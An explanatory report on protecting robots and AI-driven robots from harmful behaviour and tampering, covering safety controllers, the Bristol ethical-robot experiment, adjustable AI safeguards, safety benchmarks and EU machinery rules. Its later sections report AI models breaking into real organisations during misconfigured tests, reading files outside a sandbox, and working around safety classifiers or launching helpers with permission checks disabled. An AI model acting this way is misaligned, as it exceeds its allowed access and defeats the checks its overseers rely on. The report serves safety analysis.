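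| Sit or kneel, with a separate timer that cuts the power | The timer and a power switch, if the software fails | The robot falls if it has not sat down in time |

The timer is probably the best protection against an intruder because it does not depend on the locomotion computer. If someone presses an emergency-stop button wired to the timer, the robot has two seconds to sit down before it loses power, whatever its software commands. Two seconds is a long time if the robot is attacking someone, so it may need a second button that cuts the power immediately. Neither button should rely on the robot's ordinary remote control, which stopped working in Qu's demonstration.

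A separate safety controller could also limit the speed and force of each joint. These limits are harder to set for a legged robot than for a slow-moving arm, because a legged robot that trips has to move its legs quickly to stay upright. Limits that are too tight may prevent it from recovering, but limits loose enough for every recovery may also allow a hard kick. The arms might have stricter limits than the legs, at least in robots that do not use their arms for balance. The limits would also need protection from changes, for instance through digital signatures and verified start-up.

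ISO has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need continuous control to stay upright. It was still in development in 2025, after all the Unitree models in these disclosures had gone on sale, so Unitree could not have designed them to a finished version. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it may also not apply to a robot dog in a home or on a police patrol.

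## A robot with an ethics setting: the Bristol experiment

A limit on speed or force applies whatever the robot's task is. Some roboticists want to go further and give robots rules for judging how each possible action would affect people. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a small robot of this kind. It helped a second robot, which stood in for a person, win a game. By changing one line of code, they made the first robot compete with the second or work against it.

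In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) described the experiment and still recommended building ethical robots. They described it again in the conference version (2018), which has the same title, but there they seriously doubted that robots in safety-critical jobs should make ethical decisions at all.

### The game and the Ethical Layer

The researchers modelled their game on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Two marked spots on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 m arena served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. Two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, played the game. The red robot stood in for a person and walked towards one of the buttons. Only the blue robot, its assistant, had information about which button was correct. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and a desktop computer controlled them over Wi-Fi.

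The robot assistant had an "Ethical Layer", a program that supplements its ordinary controller and can override it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, recommended keeping this layer separate so that it could check actions before the robot carried them out and engineers could verify it independently. Their argument resembles the one for a separate safety controller, but the Ethical Layer also has to predict what a person will do.

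About once a second, the layer generated five possible actions for the assistant: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It then predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed the stand-in was heading for the button closest to its direction of movement, and extended both robots' paths at their current speeds. If the paths came within 0.5 m, it predicted that the robots would stop there, because both had obstacle avoidance. It also assumed that the stand-in would go wherever the assistant pointed.

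Finally, the layer scored each of the five predicted outcomes. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, it made the assistant carry out the action whose outcome scored highest.

### One formula and three scoring rules

The score depends on d, the predicted final distance in metres between a robot and the wrong button:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−β(d − t))), with β = 10 and t = 0.25.

The constant t is the distance at which the score is exactly one half, and β determines how steeply the score rises around that point. A robot on the wrong button (d = 0) scores 0.08, one half a metre away scores 0.92, and one a metre away scores more than 0.99. The layer computed one value of q for the stand-in and another for the assistant. The line of code that the researchers changed determined which value counted:

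- The helpful robot used the stand-in's value.
- The competitive robot used its own value.
- The aggressive robot used the stand-in's value with a minus sign.

Suppose the buttons are a metre apart. The table gives the scores for the actions that matter most.

| Stand-in is heading for | Assistant's action | Stand-in's predicted distance from the wrong button | Helpful score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
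| Wrong button | Does nothing | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Wrong button | Points to the correct button | 1 m | 0.999 | −0.999 |
| Correct button | Does nothing | 1 m | 0.999 | −0.999 |
| Correct button | Points to the wrong button | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |

When the stand-in heads for the wrong button, the helpful robot points to the correct one, because 0.999 is higher than 0.08. The aggressive robot does nothing, because −0.08 is higher than −0.999. When the stand-in heads for the correct button, the helpful robot does nothing and the aggressive robot points to the wrong one. The minus sign does not change the gap between the best and worst scores, so the aggressive robot passes the 0.2 threshold whenever the helpful one does.

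The robots behaved this way in the arena, where the researchers showed three runs for each combination of assistant type and first choice by the stand-in. The competitive robot always went to the correct button. If the stand-in was going there too, the robot blocked its path. Otherwise, it let the stand-in walk to the wrong button.

The result depends little on the small number of runs, eighteen, because reversing the sign of a score must reverse the ranking. Vanderelst and Winfield call it "hardly surprising". The experiment is weaker evidence about people, because the stand-in was programmed to follow the assistant's pointing, whereas a person who had lost twice by doing so would probably stop.

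### Three risks and Winfield's remedies

In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, a blog post about the conference paper, Winfield (2018) named three risks: unscrupulous manufacturers, ethics settings that users can adjust, and hacking.

A manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour to exploit vulnerable customers or gain a market advantage. Winfield compares this with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that cheated emissions tests. He sees no technical remedy, and relies on manufacturers' fear of being found out and on standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Digital signatures would not help, because the manufacturer would normally hold the secret key.

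With adjustable settings, a user or support engineer could push the robot's behaviour outside acceptable bounds, by mistake or on purpose. This would be easy if the rules were in a readable text file, much like the written instructions that steer a language model. Winfield's remedy is to build the rules into the robot so that neither users nor support engineers can reach them. In their paper on the architecture, he and Vanderelst had listed different settings for different users as an advantage. Fixed rules also make a bad rule harder to correct, and they would not have prevented the change in Bristol, since the researchers edited the program and not a user setting.

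Winfield considers hacking the most serious risk, and imagines an intruder turning a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. He suggests encrypting the rules or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server, but expects neither to stop an intruder willing to steal the keys. Encryption is the weaker of the two because, as with Unitree's firmware updates, it does not necessarily show who wrote the rules. He concludes that engineering alone cannot guarantee the security of such robots, and that regulation and legislation are also needed.

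Winfield had been more optimistic in August 2016, when he wrote in *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* that the benefits "far outweigh the risks" (Winfield, 2016). The experiment had not changed since, so he seems to have given more weight to the risk of intrusion.

### What a failed authentication should trigger

The two versions of the paper differ on what should happen if the server does not confirm the rules. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that a failure would disable the robot. In 2018, they wrote that it would disable only the robot's ethics, and the robot would keep working without them. Winfield's post repeats the 2018 version. They do not explain the change.

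The two defaults would have had much the same effect in the Bristol arena, because the assistant had no goal of its own and stood still unless the layer gave it a task.

For a robot with a job, the safer default depends on what the ethical rules are for. If they only add help, such as pointing out a mistake, the robot can carry on without them as long as its ordinary safety functions still work. If they prevent harmful actions, the robot should stop instead, if it can do so safely, because switching the rules off removes a protection just when somebody may be tampering with the robot. An intruder could disable the rules without altering them, simply by blocking the connection to the server.

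A driverless car on a motorway cannot just switch off, nor can a care robot that is lifting a patient. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, provides a better model. If a failure prevents the system from driving, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². From 30 m/s (108 km/h), that takes at least 7.5 seconds and about 113 m. The vehicle may move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The regulation does not mention ethical rules, but a manufacturer could treat failed authentication as a failure of this kind.

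The robot's response should also depend on why the check failed. If the server does not respond, the most likely cause is a network fault, and the robot could keep using the last verified rules for a limited time. If the check shows that someone has altered the rules, the robot should enter its safe state and stay there until a technician has examined it.

Disabling every robot that fails to reach the server, as in the 2016 version, would let one outage halt a whole fleet. A robot could instead check a digital signature on its own hardware, without the server, and do so before it starts moving, when refusing to run is safest.

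### Whether explicit ethics makes a robot uniquely vulnerable

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" to cyberattack because a few rules govern their behaviour. They think it would be far harder for an intruder to turn a robot without such rules into a weapon.

Part of this is convincing. The assistant already had a method for predicting where the stand-in would go and how it would respond to pointing, and the researchers did not have to rewrite it to make the assistant aggressive. An intruder who took over a robot without such a method would have to add one before the robot could mislead anyone as effectively.

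But the experiment did not test the comparison. It had no robot without an Ethical Layer, and the researchers were editing their own program, so they did not have to break in. The experiment measured how small the harmful change was, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to make.

Other robots can become dangerous through a small change. IOActive's researchers loosened the limits of a Universal Robots arm just by changing values in its safety configuration. A driverless car without ethical rules still has to predict where pedestrians will walk, and its software may well score possible paths with a penalty for passing close to someone. Reversing that penalty would be as small a change as the one in Bristol. So explicit ethics is one of several reasons a robot might contain a score that an intruder could reverse.

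The single reversible score was also a design choice, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Winfield's 2016 post. The reader proposed a separate processor, wired directly to the motor controls, that would shut the motors down if it predicted harm to a person. Another reader suggested combining the ethical score with an effectiveness score, so that reversing the total would select harmful but ineffective actions. The separate processor is the stronger idea, because an intruder who can edit one line of the scoring code can probably edit two, but would have to break into a second device to defeat the processor.

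The Bristol robots had a modest version of such a protection. Their obstacle avoidance ran in the ordinary controllers, outside the Ethical Layer, so even the competitive robot was programmed to stop short of the stand-in. But obstacle avoidance could not prevent the aggressive robot from pointing to the wrong button, because a robot that gives advice can do harm by misleading someone while obeying all its physical limits.

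Winfield wants every robot to be designed to avoid harm, even if it has no explicit ethics. He follows the philosopher James Moor in distinguishing robots that reason with ethical rules from robots that are only designed to avoid harm.

### Who should choose a driverless car's setting

Scholars of driverless cars have debated whether passengers should have their own ethics setting. It would matter in an unavoidable accident, such as when the car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and kill its passenger. In *Here's a terrible idea* (2014), the philosopher Patrick Lin warned that such a setting might free the manufacturer from blame and leave the user solely responsible.

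*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explored the case for giving passengers the choice. The knob runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. A passenger who sets it to x gives their own life a weight of x and another person's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the course with the lower result.

Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves, which has the lower score. If the pedestrian's risk is 70% instead, driving on scores 0.28 and the car drives on. An impartial car, with x at 0.5, would still swerve, because swerving would score 0.25 and driving on 0.35.

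Contissa and colleagues argue for the knob mainly on legal grounds. Criminal law may excuse a driver who sacrifices others to save their own life, but a programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger and may have no such excuse. With a knob, the passenger makes the choice, and might be excused but could still have to pay compensation. Contissa and colleagues also expect that many people would refuse to use a car with a compulsory impartial setting. They cite surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers.

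Contissa and colleagues accept that selfishness needs a limit. A passenger who values their own life 99 times as highly as another person's would have the car kill a pedestrian with certainty rather than face a 2% risk of dying themselves. They would make the manufacturer liable if the knob allowed an illegal choice, and they expect higher insurance premiums for egoistic settings.

Gogoll and Müller want the state to impose one setting that minimises harm to everyone affected. Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that they think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off when all do so. In an invented example, a town of a million people has 100 cars each year that must kill either their single passenger or two pedestrians. Everyone is equally likely to be in any of these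 positions.

| Your car | Everyone else's cars | Your yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Impartial | 100 in a million |
| Selfish | Impartial | Almost zero |
| Impartial | Selfish | 300 in a million |
| Selfish | Selfish | 200 in a million |

A selfish setting lowers your own risk by 100 in a million, whatever the others do. If everyone chooses it, twice as many people die as under a compulsory impartial setting. This argument for a compulsory setting is sound if such dilemmas are common enough to matter. If they are very rare, a compulsory setting could put people off cars that are otherwise safer, and so cause more deaths than it prevents.

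Bracanović rejects both a personal ethics setting and a compulsory one, arguing that each uses some people merely as a means of saving others. He would give cars no rule for choosing one life over another. A car without such a rule would still hit somebody in an unavoidable accident, but it would contain no ranking of lives for an intruder to reverse.

The 2022 EU regulation prohibits systems in the vehicles it covers from weighing lives by personal characteristics or prioritising the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside it. This appears to exclude the knob's egoistic settings, though the regulation does not require manufacturers to minimise deaths.

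A compulsory setting would also be easier to protect from tampering. The car could reject any value except the approved one, and an inspector would know which value to expect. A car with a knob has to accept the passenger's changes, so an intruder's change could look like the passenger's choice.

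## Adjustable safeguards in AI models, and in robots that run on them

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote their robot's ethical rules by hand, so they could find the one line that reversed them. Many newer robots run on large AI models, which learn from text, images and video, and no single line in such a model makes it refuse a request. Its safeguards are in several places, and different people control each one. Like robot manufacturers, developers make some of these safeguards adjustable because a game studio, a hospital and a security firm need different limits.

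### Where a model's safeguards sit

The first safeguards come from training. After a model has learned from a large body of data, its developer trains it further on how to respond. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases this stage on a document it calls Claude's constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the document's principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Changing these safeguards requires access to the weights, and for most commercial models only the developer has that access. If a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can retrain the model.

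A business that builds a product on a model usually adds written instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. The business can rewrite these instructions in minutes. The user's messages are also instructions, but they normally carry less authority than the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its newest models, found that safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chat website improved how the models handled harmful requests.

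Filters are separate programs that examine requests or answers and block some of them. The developer runs these filters and may let a business adjust some of them. The developer also sets account permissions on its own servers. These determine which models, filters and tools a customer gets.

Training and written instructions make a model less likely to produce a harmful answer, but they cannot stop one that it produces anyway. A filter works outside the model, so it can block that answer.

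### What customers may loosen

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a later version from December. In its explanation of the document, OpenAI writes that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the higher level should take precedence in a conflict. For example, a user who wants the model to mock them can override the default against abuse, but neither users nor developers can override the rule against helping someone make a bomb.

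Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also ranks the company first, "operators" (the businesses that build on its models) second and users third. *Claude's New Constitution*, a blog post for engineers, gives explicit content on a suitable platform as an example of a default that operators can change. The constitution also contains hard constraints, such as a ban on giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

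Google gives developers who use its Gemini models a set of filters with adjustable thresholds. Google's *Safety settings* suggests that video game developers might allow more "dangerous" content in their game's dialogue. The filters are off by default, so a business that never opens the settings relies on the model's training and on protections that Google always keeps on. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover. Google's *Safety and content filters* also describes a fixed filter for personal data in its cloud service.

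| | A business may loosen | A user may loosen | No customer may loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Defaults | Defaults, unless the business has restricted them | Root-level rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb |
| Anthropic | Defaults, within the company's bounds | Some defaults, within what the business allows | Hard constraints, such as the one on bioweapons |
| Google | Thresholds of the adjustable filters | Nothing, unless the business's product offers the setting | Built-in protections against severe harms |

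The companies can rewrite everything in the last column. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the table also shows how the model is supposed to respond, which is weaker than a lock. Anthropic found that its newest model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model also accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A model may accept a user's claim to have permission, whereas changing a robot arm's speed limit at its control screen at least requires a password, even if the password is printed in the manual.

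### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for customers Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic began this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient to release such a model publicly.

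Access to Mythos depends on the customer, and Anthropic checks applicants through a separate programme for each field. At the release, Anthropic could already relax the biology safeguards through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and it planned to include Mythos 5.1 in the Cyber Verification Program "in the near future". According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), only certain US organisations had access at first. Any business with a Claude Enterprise subscription can also use Mythos indirectly, through a product that Anthropic limits to scanning software for flaws and suggesting repairs for a person to review.

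Fable's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. First, a probe, which is a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the blocked request, so Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

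The filter restricts powerful capabilities. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known crashes in an outdated version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. With safeguards off, the model produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic considers it extremely difficult to get round Fable's safeguards, "though not impossible". The company also concedes that the filter blocks some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin.

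When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless requests. In a hypothetical million requests, suppose 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. Legitimate customers may therefore want the filter switched off, just as machine operators want a guard out of the way. The older model's answer reduces that incentive because wrongly blocked customers still get some help.

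### The misconfigured tests

A developer sometimes has to run its models without safeguards. Anthropic obtained all the cybersecurity results for Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, because testing with them on would not have shown what the underlying model can do. The main protection for everyone else during such a test is to isolate the model so that it can attack only practice targets.

That isolation failed in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A robot in maintenance mode still moves slowly, but if Anthropic ran these tests with the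 safeguards off too, isolation was the only barrier left, and a configuration error removed it.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the disclosures, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Isolation also has to keep the model itself from getting out. When an outside partner tested Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment in which it ran) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

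### From an instruction to a movement

Google DeepMind divides control of a robot between two models. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) gives the example of a humanoid asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, works out the steps from the request and the camera images, then sends them to a vision-language-action model, which converts images and words into motor commands. The humanoid walks to the table, picks up the can, takes it to the shelves and puts it down. Meanwhile, the reasoning model tracks progress and can have a failed step repeated.

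The reasoning model can act only through controls that a developer has connected to it. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers declare these controls as "tools", which may include a vision-language-action model, a navigation program or Google Search. The list of tools is also a safeguard, because a model with no tool for opening the oven can open it only if another tool allows it to.

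Models without robot training can also control some robots. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of new models, a general chat model could "on a good run" walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove. The model wrote and downloaded its own tools. The models tested could not control a humanoid without a separately trained movement program.

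### Google DeepMind's layers of safety

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. It groups them into semantic, physical and operational safety. Semantic safety concerns what a situation means for people. In one example, a model given a video of a child near an electrical socket identifies the risk of a shock and estimates the last moment when someone could intervene.

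The models can also stop a robot when a person comes close. The same page, written for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. Neither they nor Parada describes the newer version as safety-rated.

A model that does well in tests can still fail often at work. A model that stopped for 999 people out of 1,000 would do very well on most benchmarks, but on a robot that meets 100 people a day, it would fail about every ten days. The safety functions of a Universal Robots arm must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

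Timing is another difficulty. When Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. The test did not measure reactions to people, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s that noticed a person 0.96 seconds late would travel another 1.4 m before it began to brake.

Google DeepMind also tells users that they are responsible for using the models and equipment safely. It has not tested the models on every make of robot, and someone at the site still has to set the speed and force limits.

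### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

ASIMOV is Google DeepMind's series of safety tests for models that control robots. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying such robots, describes the three parts of ASIMOV-2.0. One tests whether a model recognises the risk and severity of injuries, another whether it stays within the limits of a particular robot body, and the last whether it detects a danger developing in a video. When models had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together, every major model violated at least 30% of the constraints. These were 2025 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

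In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model's decisions during a task. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model should refuse tasks that break operating limits and trigger a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person is too close. It should not give the vision-language-action model tasks it probably cannot do, and it should ask a person for help if an instruction is unclear. A model that assigns a 10 kg load to an arm built for 5 kg would fail the first requirement.

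Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 followed safety instructions and detected people better than its predecessor and other leading models. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to a separate technical report for the ASIMOV-Agentic results. The announcements do not give a score on that benchmark, so it is hard to assess from them the company's claim that ER 2 is its safest robotics model.

A newer benchmark from outside the company gives figures for current models. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real robot arm. They tested six general models on it, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Between 9.06% and 76.92% of runs ended in harm, depending on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

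"Harm" here includes potential harm, so a knife carried over someone's hand counts even if it never falls. The highest figure equals 10 out of 13, which suggests that it comes from the real arm, where there were too few tasks to rank the models precisely. The rates show that current models can miss hazards that most adults would notice, but many of the tasks were traps, so the rates do not predict how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary kitchen.

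No benchmark certifies a robot. *ARC* points out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not determine what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site, though it is arguing for its own certification scheme. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the tests of whether a model intervenes in time, including ASIMOV-2.0's videos, do not measure the full delay on a real robot.

### Keeping the limits out of the model's reach

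Researchers have also induced model-driven robots to act against their instructions. Designers must therefore expect a model to sometimes command a dangerous movement, either by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. A separate safety controller should block any movement that exceeds limits the model cannot change, such as a top speed.

It is hard to ensure that a model cannot change the safety settings if it can search the web, write programs and use a network. Leaving the settings off its list of tools is a start, but if a default password protects them, the model may be able to find it as easily as a worker could. The model could also access a signature key stored on the same computer. A physical key switch on the safety controller gives better protection, but if the robot has hands, it should not be able to reach the switch.

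A model can get past a check without having a hostile aim. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper programs with their permission checks disabled. The company says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. People usually tape over a gate switch for a similar reason. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. At a rate just below that, a fleet of robots making a million decisions a day could produce nearly 100 such cases daily.

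### Harmful tasks done gently

Limits on speed and force do not stop a robot from doing a harmful task gently. Zhu and colleagues note that an arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. In one RoboRisk task, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and the user then asks it to put the pan in their hands. An arm could do this at 0.1 m/s with hardly any force, within every limit in its safety configuration, and still burn the person badly.

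The objection is correct, but it is a reason to add protections, since a robot that judged every task well could still hit someone because of a faulty motor or sensor. Physical limits can also prevent some gentle harms. A temperature sensor in the gripper, wired to the safety controller, could stop the arm from entering the zone around a person while it holds something hot. This ordinary interlock requires no understanding of pans or burns. The integrator can also keep knives and chemicals out of the robot's reach. These measures suit factories much better than homes, because in a factory the integrator knows what the robot will handle.

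For the remaining hazards, the robot needs a second judgement of what an action means. Zhu and colleagues built LEASH, a system in which a separate AI model examines the camera images when the user gives the task, before each action, and before steps such as opening the gripper or pouring. The model gives each task, action or step a safety score between 0 and 1, and the system allows only those that score above a threshold. Each approval covers only what was scored, so the planning model never has standing permission to move the robot.

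LEASH reduced harm for all six models, and four of them did no harm on the real arm. This is encouraging, but a robot that did harm in one task out of five would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 13 tasks without doing any. The checks also have to be fast. GPT-6 Luna, the first checker the researchers tried, took about 20 seconds per check. A task needed ten or more checks, which would have added over three minutes, so they switched to models that return only a score or a choice.

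The checker follows the same written safety policy as the planning model, so an omission in that policy could affect both. Users can edit the policy for their own site, which makes it another adjustable safeguard. They may well want to loosen it, because when controlling the real arm, some planning models became so cautious around people that they had trouble doing the work.

A designer can limit the damage from a bad edit by allowing the checker only to forbid movements. If someone then sets its threshold too low, the robot may hand over the hot pan, but it still cannot swing the pan at a person's head at 1.5 m/s.

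## The European rule against tampering and the standards behind it

The industrial robots described so far went on sale in Europe under a 2006 directive that has no separate requirement to protect safety software from deliberate changes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive and adds such a requirement. It applies from 20 January 2027, and from then on manufacturers may sell new machines in the EU only if the machines meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III.

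Robots already on the market by that date may stay there under the old rules, so the Regulation does not apply to an older MiR robot that still has its default password. It leaves cars and much of aviation to other laws, so it would not have covered Tesla's hidden setting and probably not DJI's. It also excludes machines specially designed for the police, but it probably covers a robot dog that a police force buys off the shelf.

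### What the manufacturer must protect and record

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III is called "Protection against corruption". Corruption here means an unwanted change, whether accidental or intentional. The section has four main requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them "adequately" against corruption. Hardware that gives access to critical software needs similar protection.
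- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence when somebody changes its software or configuration, with or without permission.

A robot's speed limit is clearly data of this kind. A manufacturer would struggle to defend a plain checksum as adequate protection for it after IOActive forged one in 2017, or to defend Unitree's firmware encryption, which anyone can undo and redo. But the Regulation does not define "adequately", so manufacturers will look to standards for a definition.

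Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Researchers have published enough attacks on robots that a manufacturer can hardly claim another one was unforeseeable. The words "third parties" seem to exclude the company's own workers, but the Regulation covers them elsewhere by requiring manufacturers to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it defines as misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour".

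The same section requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. "Operators" here includes the people who install, adjust, maintain and repair the machine.

Read literally, this could forbid almost any increase in speed, since a faster arm is nearly always somewhat more dangerous. A more workable reading lets people adjust a limit within a range that the manufacturer's risk assessment has covered. The manufacturer of a robot cell is usually the integrator, because a bare arm is only partly completed machinery. A workshop that builds a cell for its own use also counts as the manufacturer, so an owner who bolts an arm to a bench has to do the risk assessment too.

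The ban on hazardous changes extends to machines that learn. A robot may learn a quicker way to pack boxes, but not one that involves exceeding its speed limit or leaving its zone. Under the Regulation, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If such a system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, a notified body (an independent testing organisation) must take part in the assessment. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so these rules may not cover a model whose weights stay fixed after sale.

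### How long the logs last

The machine's log must record interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and it must remain available for five years after the upload. For self-evolving systems, data on the software's safety-related decisions must remain available for one year.

Both logs may be used "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies, when the authority gives reasons for asking. This restriction may be meant to keep employers from using the logs to monitor workers, but it also means that an injured worker cannot demand them under this rule. Section 1.1.9 does not restrict the use of the evidence it requires in this way, but it also sets no period for keeping that evidence. The five-year period for the logs starts at an "upload", so it is unclear how long a machine must keep the record of a changed speed limit if nobody uploaded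 any software.

Authorities can also ask for the source code if they need it to check compliance. They could use it to find out whether a robot arm's safety controller accepts new limits from a main computer that an intruder controls. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the safety controllers in Universal Robots' current arms do.

### When a user takes on the manufacturer's duties

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine becomes its manufacturer in law. The definition has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

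- Somebody changes the machine physically or digitally after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine therefore needs either guards or protective devices that involve modifying its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose a manufacturer allows speed limits of up to 1.0 m/s on a robot arm. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s is not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned for it. The manufacturer did not plan for an owner bypassing that range and setting 1.5 m/s. At that speed, a blow to the chest from the arm used in earlier examples could reach about 780 N. The arm would then need a scanner or a fence with a gate switch, connected to the safety controller, so the change is substantial. The test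 is what protection the change requires, so an owner who adds none still has the duties that come with a substantial modification.

The owner then has to assess the risks, draw up technical documents, carry out the required conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. If only one machine in a larger line is affected, these duties apply only to that machine. Dealers and importers face a stricter rule, under which they count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

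Non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt from a manufacturer's duties. The exemption covers someone who removes the force limit from their own robot at home, even if visitors or children are in the same room.

Taping over a gate switch is probably not a substantial modification, because the remedy is to remove the tape, not to add a guard. The Regulation leaves the protection of workers who use machines largely to national law. Its penalties apply only to manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. Member states had to notify the European Commission of those penalties by 20 October 2026. An intruder who changes a limit falls under criminal law instead.

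### EN 50742, the planned standard against corruption

Standards are voluntary, but they carry legal weight in the EU. If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list the standards it requested for the Machinery Regulation.

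EN 50742, from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, is the standard that matters most for tampering. It was in its final vote as of 5 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. It will not apply to machines installed before it is published.

A manufacturer using EN 50742 starts by listing the software, connections and data that a safety function depends on. It then estimates how likely an attack is to succeed, based on the machine's exposure, the attacker's skills and the time available. It considers this likelihood together with the possible injury and gives each safety function a "safety-related security level" from 0, for completely isolated networks, to 3, for a highly probable or almost certain attack. The draft includes worked examples, such as a packaging machine and a radio-controlled crane.

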